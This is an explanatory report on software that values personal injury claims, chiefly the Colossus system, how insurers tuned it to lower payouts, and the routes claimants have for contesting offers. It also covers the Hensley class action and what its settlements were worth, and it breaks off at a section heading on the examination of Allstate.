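# Automated Assessment of Personal Injury Claims and How Claimants Can Contest It

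## How an injury claim is valued and who can challenge the result

Automated assessment of personal injury claims is the use of software to help decide how an insurer or public compensation scheme handles an injury claim and how much it pays. Depending on the program, it sorts new claims, estimates how serious an injury is or how much it will cost, cuts medical bills, or recommends a sum to offer. The practice goes back to rule-based valuation programs of 1988. By 2026 it included language models, which can summarize a medical file or draft a letter.

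Much of this software deals with car accidents, where the sums are large. In the United States, bodily injury claims (claims for physical or psychological injury rather than property damage) make up 52.3% of what auto insurers pay for injury and vehicle damage combined, up from 44.4% in 2022. *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* (Jergler, 2026) takes these figures from a report by CCC, which supplies services and information to the auto claims and repair industries. The average payment on an injury claim has passed $30,000.

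### From accident report to release

The stages below follow a claim by a Utah driver who hurts their neck in a collision at an intersection and blames the other driver. Utah drivers carry personal injury protection (PIP), no-fault insurance that pays the first $3,000 of an injured person's medical expenses, whoever caused the accident. After that, the injured driver can claim against the other driver's insurer.

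The insurer opens a file and assigns it to an adjuster (called a claims handler in Britain), the employee or agent who investigates the claim and negotiates payment. According to the Utah Insurance Department's *Filing an Auto Claim*, Utah's rules give the insurer 15 days to answer substantively when a claimant asks for a response, and 30 days to accept or deny the claim. The insurer may take longer if it cannot finish its investigation in that time.

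In triage, the insurer sorts new claims into groups that get different staff, speed and scrutiny. A sprained neck might go to a junior adjuster with a heavy caseload, and a spinal fracture to a specialist. Predictive models can do this sorting by forecasting a claim's severity. Doctors use that word for how bad the injury is, but insurers usually mean how much the claim will cost. The forecast can also use photographs of the car. Green (2026) reported in *A $1,200 claim took eight months* that claims systems can now estimate the force of an impact and the likelihood of injury from photographs of the damage, provided that the staff who handle injuries have access to them.

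**Medical records.** The claimant sends in treatment records, bills and proof of lost wages. No Utah law lists what a claimant must supply, but the insurer may deny a claim if the claimant doesn't cooperate. Software can extract diagnoses and dates from these documents, summarize the documents, or compare each billed charge with a reference price and reduce the charge.

**Liability.** The adjuster decides whether and to what extent the insurer's own policyholder was legally responsible, and whether the accident caused the injury. A program can propose an answer here too, such as a percentage of fault based on the type of collision.

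**Valuation and offer.** Most insurers will not settle an injury claim until the claimant has finished treatment, which may be many months after the crash. The adjuster then values the claim, sometimes with a program such as Colossus, the rule-based software described in the next section, and makes an offer. The other driver's policy limit normally caps what the insurer will pay. In Utah the minimum limit is $30,000 per injured person, so for a severe injury the limit may matter more than the valuation.

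A claimant who accepts the offer signs a release, agreeing that the settlement is the only money they will ever receive from the other driver or that driver's insurer. The insurer then pays.

It is hard to establish how many injury offers start from a model. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* reports that surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together, found home and auto insurers were building models to assign claims to staff and to set settlement amounts. Auto insurers used claim models far more than home insurers did, but auto claims include vehicle damage as well as injuries, and the finding does not separate the two.

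The type of AI an insurer uses affects which errors can occur in a claim. In a presentation at the NAIC's 2026 summer meeting, the insurance rating agency AM Best distinguished predictive AI, which scores and ranks claims, from generative AI, which drafts and summarizes, and agentic AI, which uses tools to work through several steps. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* describes the control problems of each. Predictive models need checks on their validity, fairness and drift over time, and generative tools can invent content. For a claimant, this means a predictive model might produce a score that is too low, while a generative tool might write a summary containing a statement that no doctor made.

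### Special and general damages

Damages are money the law awards for harm, and they come in two kinds. Special damages are losses that a person can add up from bills and payslips, such as treatment costs and lost wages. General damages are compensation for pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life. California's courts call the two kinds "economic" and "noneconomic" damages and require jurors to state the two sums separately on the verdict form (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 3902. Economic and Noneconomic Damages*, 2025). In Britain, "general damages" can also cover future lost earnings and future care, according to LexisNexis' *General damages*, though practitioners often use the term only for pain, suffering and "loss of amenity". This report uses the narrower meaning.

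General damages leave the most room for judgment because they have no price. California's model jury instruction on pain and distress, *CACI No. 3905A* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), tells jurors that no fixed standard exists and that they must rely on the evidence and their common sense. Its notes quote a 1994 appeal decision, *Duarte v. Zachariah*, which said there is "no market price for a scar or for loss of hearing". The court's only test was what a reasonable person would estimate as fair.

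This discretion has limits. In *Dodson v. J. Pacific* (2007), a jury found that the defendant's negligence had caused an injury that required surgery to remove a disc and insert a metal plate, but awarded the plaintiff nothing for pain. The appeal court held the award inadequate as a matter of law. Between zero and an extravagant figure, though, the law gives very little guidance on the amount, and the injured person's testimony alone can be enough to support an award.

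Valuation software estimates compensation for losses that no document can establish, such as pain. A claimant can check the insurer's figure for lost wages against a payslip, but no document will show that $6,000 for eight months of neck pain is wrong. The closest check is what other people received for similar injuries, and a large insurer has thousands of those records while the claimant usually has none.

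### An example with numbers

Suppose that the Utah driver has $7,200 in medical bills and $1,800 in lost wages, so that special damages come to $9,000. The adjuster adds $11,000 for pain, which makes $20,000, and puts 20% of the blame for the collision on the claimant. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity they leave out the PIP payment.) The calculation is:

offer = (special damages + general damages) × (1 − claimant's share of fault)

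That gives $20,000 × 0.8, or $16,000. The table shows how the offer moves when one input changes.

| Assessment | Medical bills | Lost wages | Pain | Claimant's fault | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $7,200 | $1,800 | $11,000 | 20% | $16,000 |
| Bills cut by $2,000 | $5,200 | $1,800 | $11,000 | 20% | $14,400 |
| Higher share of fault | $7,200 | $1,800 | $11,000 | 30% | $14,000 |
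| Lower sum for pain | $7,200 | $1,800 | $6,000 | 20% | $12,000 |
| All three changes | $5,200 | $1,800 | $6,000 | 30% | $9,100 |

None of the three changes looks outrageous alone, but together they reduce the offer by 43%, and each could have come from a different program. A claimant who sees only the final $9,100 cannot tell which input to dispute.

A small change in the share of fault can also eliminate the payment. Utah lets people collect only if they were less than 50% at fault, so this claim is worth $10,200 at 49% and nothing at 50%. Other states have different rules.

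### Three kinds of claimant

What a claimant can do about a low figure depends less on the software than on the claimant's legal relationship to whoever is paying.

A **third-party claimant** claims against someone else's insurer and has no contract with it. The Utah driver is in this position toward the other driver's insurer, whose main obligation is to its own policyholder. *Automobile Insurance*, a guide from the Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel, the state's consumer advocate on insurance, says the company "is on their driver's side". The insurer offers to buy out the claimant's legal claim, and the claimant can turn down the offer and keep the claim.

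A **first-party claimant** claims under their own policy, for instance for PIP benefits, which in Texas also cover 80% of lost wages. The insurer decides how much the policy obliges it to pay, and it breaks the contract if it pays less than it owes. The rules for these claims also tend to be tighter. The California Department of Insurance's *So You've Had an Accident, What's Next?* (2024) lists 15 days for an insurer to acknowledge a claim and start investigating, 40 days to accept or deny it after receiving proof, and 30 days to pay after a settlement. Uninsured motorist cover falls between a first-party and a third-party claim. The claimant's own insurer pays what the uninsured driver would have owed, so the claim can include pain and suffering, and the claimant bargains over that sum with their own insurer.

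A **claimant in a statutory scheme**, most commonly workers' compensation, has rights that come from legislation. California's scheme pays for treatment and replaces part of lost wages, but it excludes damages for pain and suffering, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *I was injured at work*. The claimant receives an administrative decision. In Washington State, a government department makes this decision, which becomes final unless the department receives a written protest within 60 days (15 for vocational benefits), according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Know your rights*.

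A third-party claimant who ignores an offer still has a claim until the time limit for suing runs out, but an injured worker who ignores a decision has accepted it. One accident can also give the same person more than one kind of claim. The Utah driver is a first-party claimant for the first $3,000 of treatment and a third-party claimant for the rest, and might also have had a workers' compensation claim if the crash had happened on a work errand.

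### The routes for contesting a result

| Route | Third-party claimant (offer) | First-party claimant (decision under a contract) | Statutory claimant (administrative decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | Ask the adjuster for written reasons and send more evidence | The same | Formal protest within a deadline |
| Regulator or ombudsman | Can check the insurer's conduct but not set the amount; Britain's ombudsman is generally closed | Can check conduct against the law and the policy; Britain's ombudsman can make a binding decision | Usually the scheme's own bodies instead |
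| Arbitration or tribunal | Only if both sides agree | If the policy or state law provides for it | Appeal to a board or specialist judge |
| Court | Sue the person who caused the injury | Sue the insurer | Appeal from the board |

The NAIC advises claimants to ask the adjuster to explain decisions in writing, and says in *What you should know about filing auto claim* that the insurer "doesn't have the last word". Claimants can ask the insurer to reconsider for free, but for third-party claimants this request is informal. In Washington, by contrast, if an injured worker protests on time, the department must issue a new decision that modifies, reverses or reaffirms the old one.

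A complaint to a state insurance regulator may not settle a dispute over what a claim is worth. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner can require an insurer to explain itself but cannot determine fault, value or the amount due, according to its *What we can and can't do when you file a complaint*. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Most complaints resolved within 60 days* says that most complaints end within that time, but that the courts decide fault and damages after a car accident. Tennessee's regulator will not negotiate third-party settlements, according to the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Insurance Complaint Instructions*. Under the *Delaware Administrative Code*, Delaware's regulator takes an active part in third-party claims only where the insurer appears to be acting in bad faith.

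Regulators can act when an insurer breaks a rule. Minnesota forbids insurers to deny a liability claim merely because the driver they insure has not cooperated. In 2017 the state's Commerce Department fined two companies after finding significant compliance concerns in 41 third-party claims at American Family and seven at Bristol West. PropertyCasualty360's *2 insurance companies fined in Minnesota* (2017) reported that both reopened the claims. These insurers had refused to pay on an unlawful ground, and regulators have much less basis to act when an offer is merely low.

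Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can go further, but mainly for policyholders. They have six months from the insurer's final response to bring a complaint, and a decision binds both sides if the consumer accepts it, according to *Common car insurance complaints*, a guide by the comparison site Confused.com. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5182328*, the ombudsman ruled that she could not consider how the insurer esure had handled two children's injury claims, because their mother had not taken out the policy for their benefit. The claims followed a January 2021 crash involving their mother's car, and esure had still not dealt with them when the mother asked about them in November 2023. When asked, the ombudsman knew of no other free and impartial service that could consider the matter.

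First-party claimants may have an appraisal clause in their policy, under which each side picks an appraiser and a neutral umpire settles any difference. California's insurance department describes appraisal as a way to resolve the value of a wrecked car, so it may not help with an injury. Some policies send injury disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling. Otherwise the claimant can sue the insurer for breach of contract and, in much of the United States, for bad faith, which means unreasonably refusing or failing to pay what it owes.

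Injured workers have the most developed system for challenging a decision. In California, a worker can take a denied claim to a specialist judge, who sits without a jury and usually issues a written decision 30 to 90 days after the trial, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *If my claim was denied*. Disputes over a particular treatment go instead to independent medical review. A worker who loses at trial has 20 days, or 25 if the decision was mailed, to ask a panel of three commissioners to reconsider, and can then go to the Court of Appeal. The costs are low. According to the department's *Fact Sheet G*, a lawyer's fee is 9 to 15% of the award, filing is free, and in most cases the employer or its insurer reimburses the cost of medical reports even if the worker wins no award.

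The third-party claimant has nothing comparable, and their main remedy is to refuse the offer and sue. The defendant is normally the other driver, not the insurer. In Utah, small claims court hears claims for up to $20,000, which is just enough to cover the neck injury above at its full value. The judge or jury values the injury afresh and does not review the insurer's calculation, so a claimant can win more money without learning how the software arrived at its number. The claimant must sue within four years of the accident, and someone still negotiating when that period ends may lose the right to any payment. Suing also takes time and often a lawyer. When the gap between the offer and the claim is a few thousand dollars, many people will reasonably decide that suing isn't worth it, and the insurer knows this when it makes the offer.

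A signed release normally rules out all of these routes. If the neck gets worse a year later, the claimant bears the cost, and courts set releases aside only on narrow grounds such as fraud. The Texas counsel warns people to read anything they are asked to sign, including checks. In California workers' compensation cases, a judge must review every settlement for adequacy, even when the worker has a lawyer, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *How is my case resolved* (2023). Once approved, a lump-sum settlement is also final on the issues it covers. An adult who settles a car accident claim with the other driver's insurer ordinarily gets no such review, and signing the $9,100 offer would end the claim.

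## Rule-based valuation software, 1988 to 2005

In the neck-injury example, the $11,000 for pain was the one sum that no bill or payslip could confirm. Colossus is the program insurers have used most widely to estimate such sums. It is an expert system, which applies rules that specialists wrote in advance rather than learning patterns from data. By 2002, twelve of the top twenty insurance companies in North America used it, according to *Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages of a Personal Injury* (Bonnett, 2005), a law review note that defends the software.

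### From Australia to Allstate

According to *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), Australia's Government Insurance Office (GIO) was losing money in 1988 and asked a company called Computations to help it develop a system that would reduce claims payments. The report was published by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that wanted regulators to police such software. Beinat and Tsui, who were adding to the program, described its purpose more neutrally in *Extending COLOSSUS to Cover Compensation for Future Economic Loss* (1992) as assessing third-party claims. By then it had been in use for over two years, and staff had access to it in all of GIO's regions in New South Wales.

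Software for valuing injuries existed before Colossus. Bonnett notes that in 1983 a company called ComLaw was selling lawyers a package named P.I. Damages, which used a series of questions to arrive at a potential settlement value. A lawyer would use that package on one client's claim, whereas an insurer could use Colossus to put thousands of claims on a single scale and then decide how many dollars each point was worth.

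Computations became Continuum, which licensed Colossus to insurers in the United States. Allstate was the first American insurer to test it, and USF&G was the first to use it. Other companies took an interest after the trade press reported large savings at USF&G. Continuum merged with Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) in 1996, and Romano and Hunter list 32 insurers that had used the program by 2012. In Britain, the insurer Groupama signed a five-year deal for Colossus in February 2007. The program had come to dominate claims handling there, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *A Colossus in the Room*.

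Allstate adopted Colossus while it was rebuilding its whole claims operation. Regulators later set out the sequence in findings attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). Allstate's data showed its casualty payments rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the industry's payments. In 1993 and 1994 it worked with the consulting firm McKinsey on a new process, which it introduced in 1995 and 1996 as Claims Core Process Redesign. The process created the job of evaluation consultant, an experienced employee who reviews an injury file after the adjuster has finished investigating. The two agree on a range within which the adjuster then negotiates. Allstate also wanted the redesign to reduce the number of claimants who hired lawyers. Bonnett reports that its adjusters told injured people a lawyer would cost them about a third of the settlement and probably delay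 it.

In a slide introducing the proposals to Allstate, McKinsey predicted that they would financially hurt some medical providers, plaintiffs' lawyers and claimants, and added, "Allstate gains, others must lose." Romano and Hunter quote the slide from a 2006 book that is critical of Allstate. They also say McKinsey played a central role in persuading Allstate to adopt Colossus, but the regulators found that Allstate had begun evaluating the program separately by the time the redesign started.

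Allstate introduced the redesign and the software together, so it is hard to tell which changed what it paid. Critics often cite a fall in Allstate's payouts on car accident cases, from about 63 cents per premium dollar in 1995 to 47 cents in 2005. Michigan Auto Law (2011), a firm that represents injured people, takes these figures from *BusinessWeek* and treats them as proof that Colossus worked as advertised. But this ratio also falls when premiums rise or accidents become rarer, and it reflects every part of the redesign.

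### How Colossus turns an injury into a dollar range

The adjuster starts with the medical records, often summarizing them on a form called a dissection sheet, and then chooses a code for each injury from a list of about 600. Code 7A01, for example, stands for whiplash. (A package that the British insurer Bishopsgate adopted covered 720 injury types, according to Insurance Times.) For a common injury such as whiplash, the adjuster can use a short form, the "consolidated entry". For more complicated injuries, the adjuster uses the "directed interview", a longer series of screens with a diagram of the body to help choose the right code.

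The adjuster then records how many times the claimant visited each kind of practitioner, what medication and tests they had, whether they went into hospital, how long treatment lasted and whether there were gaps in it. The adjuster also records restricted movement, activities the claimant found difficult, and any older injury that the accident made worse. The last entries are the final prognosis and any impairment rating, which is a physician's estimate of the percentage of function the person has permanently lost.

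About 10,000 rules are applied to these entries. According to Bonnett, the rules determine which questions appear next; according to the Idaho Department of Insurance findings, they are the basis for rating how severe the injury is. The rating is given in "trauma severity points", which range from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most severe injuries. Severity here means roughly what a doctor would mean by it, since the calculation does not yet involve money.

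A mathematical curve then converts points into dollars. Settlements for similar injuries differ from place to place, so each region has its own curve. Allstate had 119 regions by 2010. The recommendation is a range whose low end is usually 20% below its high end. A separate scale gives dollar values to permanent impairment.

Suppose that the rules give the Utah driver's neck sprain 1,100 points, and that the curve for that part of Utah works out at $10 a point. The range for general damages would run from $8,800 to $11,000. At $13 a point in another region, the high end for an identical injury would be $14,300. (These figures are invented, since insurers kept the details of the program confidential under their agreements with CSC.)

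Colossus assesses nothing else, so the adjuster types in the special damages, the claimant's share of fault and any offsets, which are sums the insurer deducts, such as money the claimant has already received for the injury. The program adds the special damages to its own range, reduces the total by the claimant's share of fault and subtracts the offsets. With $9,000 in special damages, 20% fault and no offsets, the Utah driver's final range would be $14,240 to $16,000. The adjuster entered the 20% reduction and nearly half of the $20,000 from which the program calculated the $16,000, though a claimant might take that figure for a computer's valuation of the case.

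Colossus did not cover many serious injuries. Farmers, another large insurer, excluded deaths, spinal cord and brain injuries, severe burns, claimants aged one or younger, and claims that would obviously reach the policy limit, according to a federal court's 2004 opinion, *In Re Farmers Insurance Exchange Claims Representatives' Overtime Pay Litigation*. According to Bonnett, Colossus also could not evaluate post-traumatic stress disorder, dental injuries or scarring. Most settlements that insurers reached with the program were for $15,000 or less, because sprains and other soft-tissue injuries make up the bulk of claims.

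### What the adjuster chooses

The program's rules are fixed, but the entries depend on how the adjuster reads the medical file. Romano and Hunter give the example of a patient whose neck scan shows a herniated disc. The radiologist reports it, and the treating neurologist agrees and plans treatment that could include surgery. The insurer has trained its adjuster to check whether the scan report also says that the disc is pressing on the spine. If it doesn't, the adjuster may enter a soft-tissue injury, which neither doctor diagnosed, and the program then produces a substantially lower range.

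The prognosis has a large effect on the result too, and medical records do not always settle which one is right. Bonnett lists five choices:

- resolution undetermined
- no complaint, resolved
- complaint, no more treatment
- complaint, further treatment
- complaint, guarded prognosis

Her note opens with an invented patient with a broken thigh bone. After a year the doctor releases her from active care, with home exercises and follow-up as needed, though her leg still aches now and then. An adjuster could defend at least two of the five codes for this patient. Romano and Hunter worry that insurers encourage adjusters to pick the cheaper one.

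An insurer can also lower the software's valuations through its instructions to adjusters. It can forbid them to enter likely future treatment or impairment ratings, or have them enter medical bills that other software has already reduced. It can also encourage them to look for any reason to reduce the sum because the claimant was partly at fault. Adjusters often don't mention this reduction, so the claimant cannot dispute it.

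Mark Romano, the main author of *Low Ball*, had been Allstate's top in-house expert on Colossus and was responsible for tuning it there. He told the *Chicago Tribune* that adjusters had picked codes that yielded lower values (Yerak, *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*). He had sued Allstate over medical leave and settled for what he called a nominal amount, but he denied that this was behind his criticism. Allstate replied that its claims handling complied with state laws and helped give claimants fair payments. Unlike most of its critics, Romano knew the system from the inside, but *Low Ball* gives no count of how often adjusters entered codes that the records did not support.

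Adjusters could also push the number up. Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sold a competing program, told potential clients in a discussion paper that adjusters learned over time how to answer the questions to get the figure they wanted. It reported that many of them said, "I know how to outsmart Colossus". ISO called the extra payments "leakage". Romano and Hunter presume that these adjusters thought the claimants deserved more. An adjuster with a heavy caseload might also have wanted a number that would close the file, and the paper has no evidence to separate these motives.

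### Setting the dollar values

Colossus did not come with an insurer's dollar values for injuries, so they had to be supplied during installation. CSC began by running a benchmark session, in which experienced adjusters who knew a region's claims discussed hypothetical injuries until they agreed on values. The session resembles "round-tabling", the older practice in which an insurer's most experienced claims staff met to value injuries by comparing settlements and jury verdicts. PropertyCasualty360's *Limiting Bad Faith Exposure* (2008) calls Colossus an electronic version of round-tabling.

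The insurer then carried out a closed-file study, in which it entered a sample of settled claims into the program and compared each recommendation with what it had paid. It could move the curve until recommendations and payments matched, but it was not required to stop there. *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must* (Plitt, 2013) explains that insurers customized the software to fit their settlement philosophies as well as their claims history. Harleston (1999) reported to Connecticut legislators that, according to a CSC executive, the program standardized the values of injuries while the insurer assigned the dollars. CSC's contracts also made tuning decisions the insurer's responsibility.

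The measure that insurers used for this is the payment rate, the total paid on a group of claims divided by the total that the software recommended for them. (The recommended figure is the high end of the range.) Rearranged for a single claim, the formula is:

recommended high end = amount paid in the past ÷ payment rate

At a rate of 1.00, the recommended range for a claim that the insurer once settled for $10,000 has a high end of $10,000. At 1.25, the high end is $10,000 ÷ 1.25, or $8,000, so raising the rate by 25% cuts the recommendation by 20%. Romano and Hunter use this example to show how one setting can lower offers on every claim at once. The table also includes the low end of the range, which is 20% below the high end.

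| Payment rate | Low end | High end | Cut in the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $8,000 | $10,000 | none |
| 1.10 | $7,273 | $9,091 | 9% |
| 1.25 | $6,400 | $8,000 | 20% |

Even at 1.00, the old settlement is at the top of the new range, so an adjuster who always stays within the range will pay less on average than before.

Some evidence suggests that Allstate chose a lower level. An internal memo described Colossus as "tuned about 20% less" than the average its regions had been paying. According to the memo, adjusters could pay above the range within their authority, but they and the evaluation consultants preferred to stay within or below it. John Tyler, CSC's director of Colossus services, testified in 2008 that a customer could potentially save 15% through tuning. Another CSC executive agreed that the tuning could go up or down like a water spigot. Regulators who later examined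 Allstate found no institutional underpayment, though they did not review individual files.

A low starting level can also be hard to detect afterward. Once adjusters are paying around $8,000 on claims that used to settle for $10,000, the insurer's newest data will show a payment rate close to 1.00. Anyone who compares the program only with recent settlements will conclude that it is accurate.

### What the vendors promised

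Most of the public evidence on savings comes from one lawsuit, *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, and is available mainly through *Low Ball*. The appendix to *Low Ball*, by former Texas insurance commissioner J. Robert Hunter, excerpts documents and depositions that the court had released. These excerpts may not be typical, because an advocacy group chose them and millions of other pages remained confidential.

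One slide in a CSC presentation listed what Colossus does, such as eliminating subjectivity. Another listed what it "really" does, beginning with "Lowers indemnity payouts". A later slide gave average savings of 19.8%. Tyler confirmed in his deposition that the average had been about 19 or 19.8% for a number of customers at one point in time. Continuum had projected that Allstate would save $307,885,003 across all its coverages, including $264,247,881 on bodily injury and uninsured motorist claims. This was the seller's forecast, and Romano and Hunter do not say what period it covered.

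According to notes Westfield Insurance took in 1999 on other companies' experience, Ohio Casualty saved 30% when adjusters used the program correctly. Staff at Grange Insurance told Westfield that they considered the program ineffective if they did not see loss dollars trending downward.

The best evidence on how long such savings lasted comes from ISO, which had bought a rival program, Claims Outcome Advisor, in December 2000. In a discussion paper, ISO accepted that Colossus had saved about 20% on average in insurers' pilot projects, but called the industry's often-quoted figure "a mixture of folklore and performance". It said that savings later fell to between 1% and 7% at most companies as adjusters learned how to answer the program's questions to get the figure they wanted. According to the paper, Claims Outcome Advisor would prevent this by recording every assessment and notifying a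 supervisor if an adjuster ran the same claim eight or ten times in search of a higher number. ISO also claimed that its product was designed to save 25% to 50% more than any other.

Hunter treats ISO's acceptance of the 20% figure as an admission against its own interest, which is only partly right. ISO was selling a similar program, so it wanted customers to believe that Colossus lost its effect but also that such programs save money. A third vendor, Mitchell International, offered a similar product called Claims IQ, but *Low Ball* has no comparable savings figures for it.

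### The case for consistency

Insurers and their defenders say Colossus replaced worse methods. Lawyers and adjusters had traditionally valued pain by multiplying special damages by some factor, setting a price for each day of treatment, or looking up jury verdicts. Bonnett applies all three methods to her patient with the broken thigh bone, who has $50,000 in special damages and a year of treatment.

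| Method | Resulting value of the claim |
|---|---|
| Special damages multiplied by 3 to 10 | $150,000 to $500,000 |
| $100 to $500 a day for 365 days, plus special damages | $86,500 to $232,500 |
| Two Ohio jury verdicts | $128,800 to $250,000 |

The multiplier also treats lower earners unfairly. If two people have the same injury, the same pain and the same time off work, the one who earns $15 an hour gets twice as much for wages and pain as the one who earns $7.50. Jury verdicts exist for only a small fraction of claims. An Arizona court compared valuing these claims to "throwing darts at a board". Bonnett argues that Colossus uses each person's own medical records, requires the adjuster to read them, and applies one standard to everyone. It can also warn the adjuster when a course of treatment looks unusually long.

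These are real advantages, and they might have helped a claimant whose adjuster would have guessed low. But similar sums for similar injuries can still be too low. Greater consistency alone would raise some offers and lower others. An average drop of 20% means either that insurers had been overpaying by about that much or that they chose to pay less. Allstate's spokesman said the company had both overpaid and underpaid injury claims in the past. CSC consultants were advised internally to say "consistency" or "benefit" instead of "savings", because senior managers at insurers disliked the word "savings". A 2005 internal email expressed doubt that clients had spent "millions of dollars on Colossus just to get consistent".

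Insurers differed in how strictly they held adjusters to the software's valuation. Some took what they called the "hammer" approach, requiring adjusters to use the program and settle within its range, while St. Paul Insurance left the decision to the adjuster. At Farmers, adjusters used Colossus in about 70% of claims. Of those claims, about 30% settled above the range, 13% below it and 57% within it. Adjusters had to document why they settled outside the range, but needed a supervisor's approval only to settle above it.

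These figures come from the overtime case brought by Farmers' adjusters. An employer could avoid paying overtime if the job required independent judgment, so Farmers had reason to stress how much its adjusters decided for themselves. The judge agreed that those handling injury claims used considerable judgment and found that Colossus could not take account of a witness's credibility or the quality of the claimant's lawyer. In the first version of the opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *In Re Farmers Ins. Exchange Claims Representatives Overtime Pay Litigation* (2003), the judge also called the program a waste of over $10 million a year and "more of a colossal failure" than a practical help. In courtroom demonstrations, it had produced values that the judge considered plainly too low and likely to cause unnecessary lawsuits. The amended opinion of 2004 omits those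 remarks but keeps the finding that Colossus cannot replace an adjuster's judgment.

### How claimants' lawyers responded

When Allstate began using Colossus, the public knew very little about how it worked, and insurers' non-disclosure agreements with CSC kept it that way. Lawyers for injured people obtained information through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and shared it with one another. A seminar called "How to Hammer Allstate" drew a record audience in Washington State. By 2005 there were dozens of articles about the program, but Bonnett considered few of them accurate.

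Their practical advice was about the data entered into Colossus. If the program gave points for difficulty with daily activities, the claimant needed a record of each difficulty. One videotape for lawyers, *Secrets to Increasing Colossus Settlements*, came with a sample letter telling new clients to write down everything the injury prevented them from doing. In 2001 a lawyer named Rodney Pillsbury published a demand letter he had addressed to Colossus instead of the adjuster.

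Good records could correct a missing symptom or a wrong prognosis if the adjuster entered them, but claimants had a harder time checking whether the adjuster had. After each session, Colossus generated a report, called a consultation, that summarized the adjuster's entries and the recommended range. In 2012, Romano and Hunter were still urging regulators to make insurers give claimants a copy. Better records also did not change how the insurer had tuned the program. A claimant who documented every symptom would get all the severity points the rules allowed, but the insurer would still convert them to dollars at the rate it had chosen. Policyholders who wanted to challenge that rate had to sue over the use of the program itself, as a group in New Mexico did in 1999.

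## Lawsuits and the multistate examination of Allstate, 2005 to 2015

The largest lawsuit over Colossus began on February 7, 2005, when Georgia Hensley sued in the state court of Miller County, Arkansas. Hensley had a policy with Encompass, an Allstate company that had used the program to assess Hensley's injury. The defendants were CSC, the seller of Colossus, and several hundred insurers. The case was largely over by 2009, when state regulators opened an examination of Allstate.

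### The Hensley class action

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Hensley's class consisted of first-party claimants who had used their own coverage because the driver at fault had no insurance or too little. It excluded third-party claimants such as the Utah driver with the neck injury.

The plaintiffs alleged that insurers had conspired to undervalue injury claims, according to Legal Newsline's *'Colossus' class action costing defendants more than $293 million*. They also alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. The suit named 584 insurance companies, according to the *Brief of 21st Century Casualty Company*, which 21st Century Insurance, a defendant in an offshoot of the case, filed with the US Supreme Court in 2012. CSC's competitors ISO and Mitchell were also defendants.

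No court decided whether the allegations were true. The insurers that settled admitted using Colossus, denied underpaying anyone and said they wanted to avoid rising legal costs. The way Judge Kirk Johnson ran such cases contributed to those costs. In the offshoot, *Basham*, he put off most of the insurers' motions to dismiss until the day of the hearing on whether the case could proceed as a class action. Meanwhile, the plaintiffs' lawyers sent the defendants 131 written questions and 189 requests for documents. In another class action in the same court, Farmers was still waiting for a ruling on its motion to dismiss after nearly seven years.

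21st Century Insurance had an obvious interest in complaining about this. But the plaintiffs' lawyers described much the same schedule, and called it "efficient", when they asked a judge in another Arkansas county to copy it, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge in Ark. Colossus class action did not 'play'*. Insurers facing years of document requests had reason to settle even a weak case, so the settlements are poor evidence that the insurers underpaid. The settlements don't clear the insurers either, since no judge or jury ever examined how the insurers had tuned the program.

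The plaintiffs' lawyers also had interests of their own. James Basham, by then the only named plaintiff in *Basham*, died in January 2010. The lawyers continued the case for months without telling the insurers, who learned of the death from a newspaper obituary. One of the lawyers told the court they had kept quiet for "strategic reasons".

Shortly after Hensley sued, Congress made this route harder for later plaintiffs by passing the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, which moved most large class actions to federal court. Lawyers kept some cases in Miller County by promising to seek less than $5 million, the threshold for a federal case. They refiled *Basham* there in December 2011 with a second plaintiff, Freda McClendon, who said an insurer had failed to pay the $25,000 limit on a policy. The insurers moved the case to federal court, and an appeals court waited for the Supreme Court to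 rule on the $5 million promise in a different case. In March 2013 the Court unanimously rejected the tactic.

### What the settlements were worth

Romano and Hunter wrote in *Low Ball*, without giving a source, that the Hensley class received over $400 million. News reports and the lawyers' own accounts support a large total, but not that claimants received that much.

By about the summer of 2007, Legal Newsline had counted more than $293 million in ten settlements, some approved and some only proposed. Hartford's accounted for over $215 million and American Standard's for over $52 million. The listed sums add up to $293 million only if those two figures include the lawyers' fees of $26 million and $27 million, so class members would have been due less than the total. In a smaller settlement, Ohio Casualty offered over $5.9 million to class members and $4 million to their lawyers.

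The $215 million figure for Hartford is doubtful, because Legal Newsline reported in 2012 that the settlements, with about 25 groups of insurers, ranged from $500,000 to $53 million. Without Hartford, the settlements on the 2007 list total about $79 million.

CSC later settled with a proposed class of more than one million claimants, according to *Computer Sciences Corporation achieves settlement in computer software class action* (2010), a notice from Jones Day, the firm that defended it. The court gave preliminary approval on March 6, 2009, as the plaintiffs' firm, Nix Patterson, announced in *Preliminary Approval in Action Against Computer Sciences*. In *Colossus Software Class Action*, Nix Patterson says that 27 families of insurers also settled, and it estimates the "collective class benefit" at over $1 billion. It does not break that number down, and some of the benefit consisted of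 changes in how insurers would use Colossus, which are hard to price.

A figure close to $400 million appears in Arkansas Business' *John Goodson's New Class-Action Strategy Takes Place of One Blocked*, which reported that the plaintiffs' firms had collected more than $420 million in fees from 23 class action settlements between 2005 and 2012. That figure covers only lawyers' fees, and not all of those cases concerned Colossus. The total also should not include *Strasen v. Allstate*, a class action over software that calculated medical bills, which settled in November 2009 (Claims Journal, 2010).

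All of these figures are estimates or amounts offered. In at least some settlements, the policy limit capped what each person could get. Over $400 million is a plausible total for what the insurers offered, but there is no confirmation that class members received it.

### The examination of Allstate

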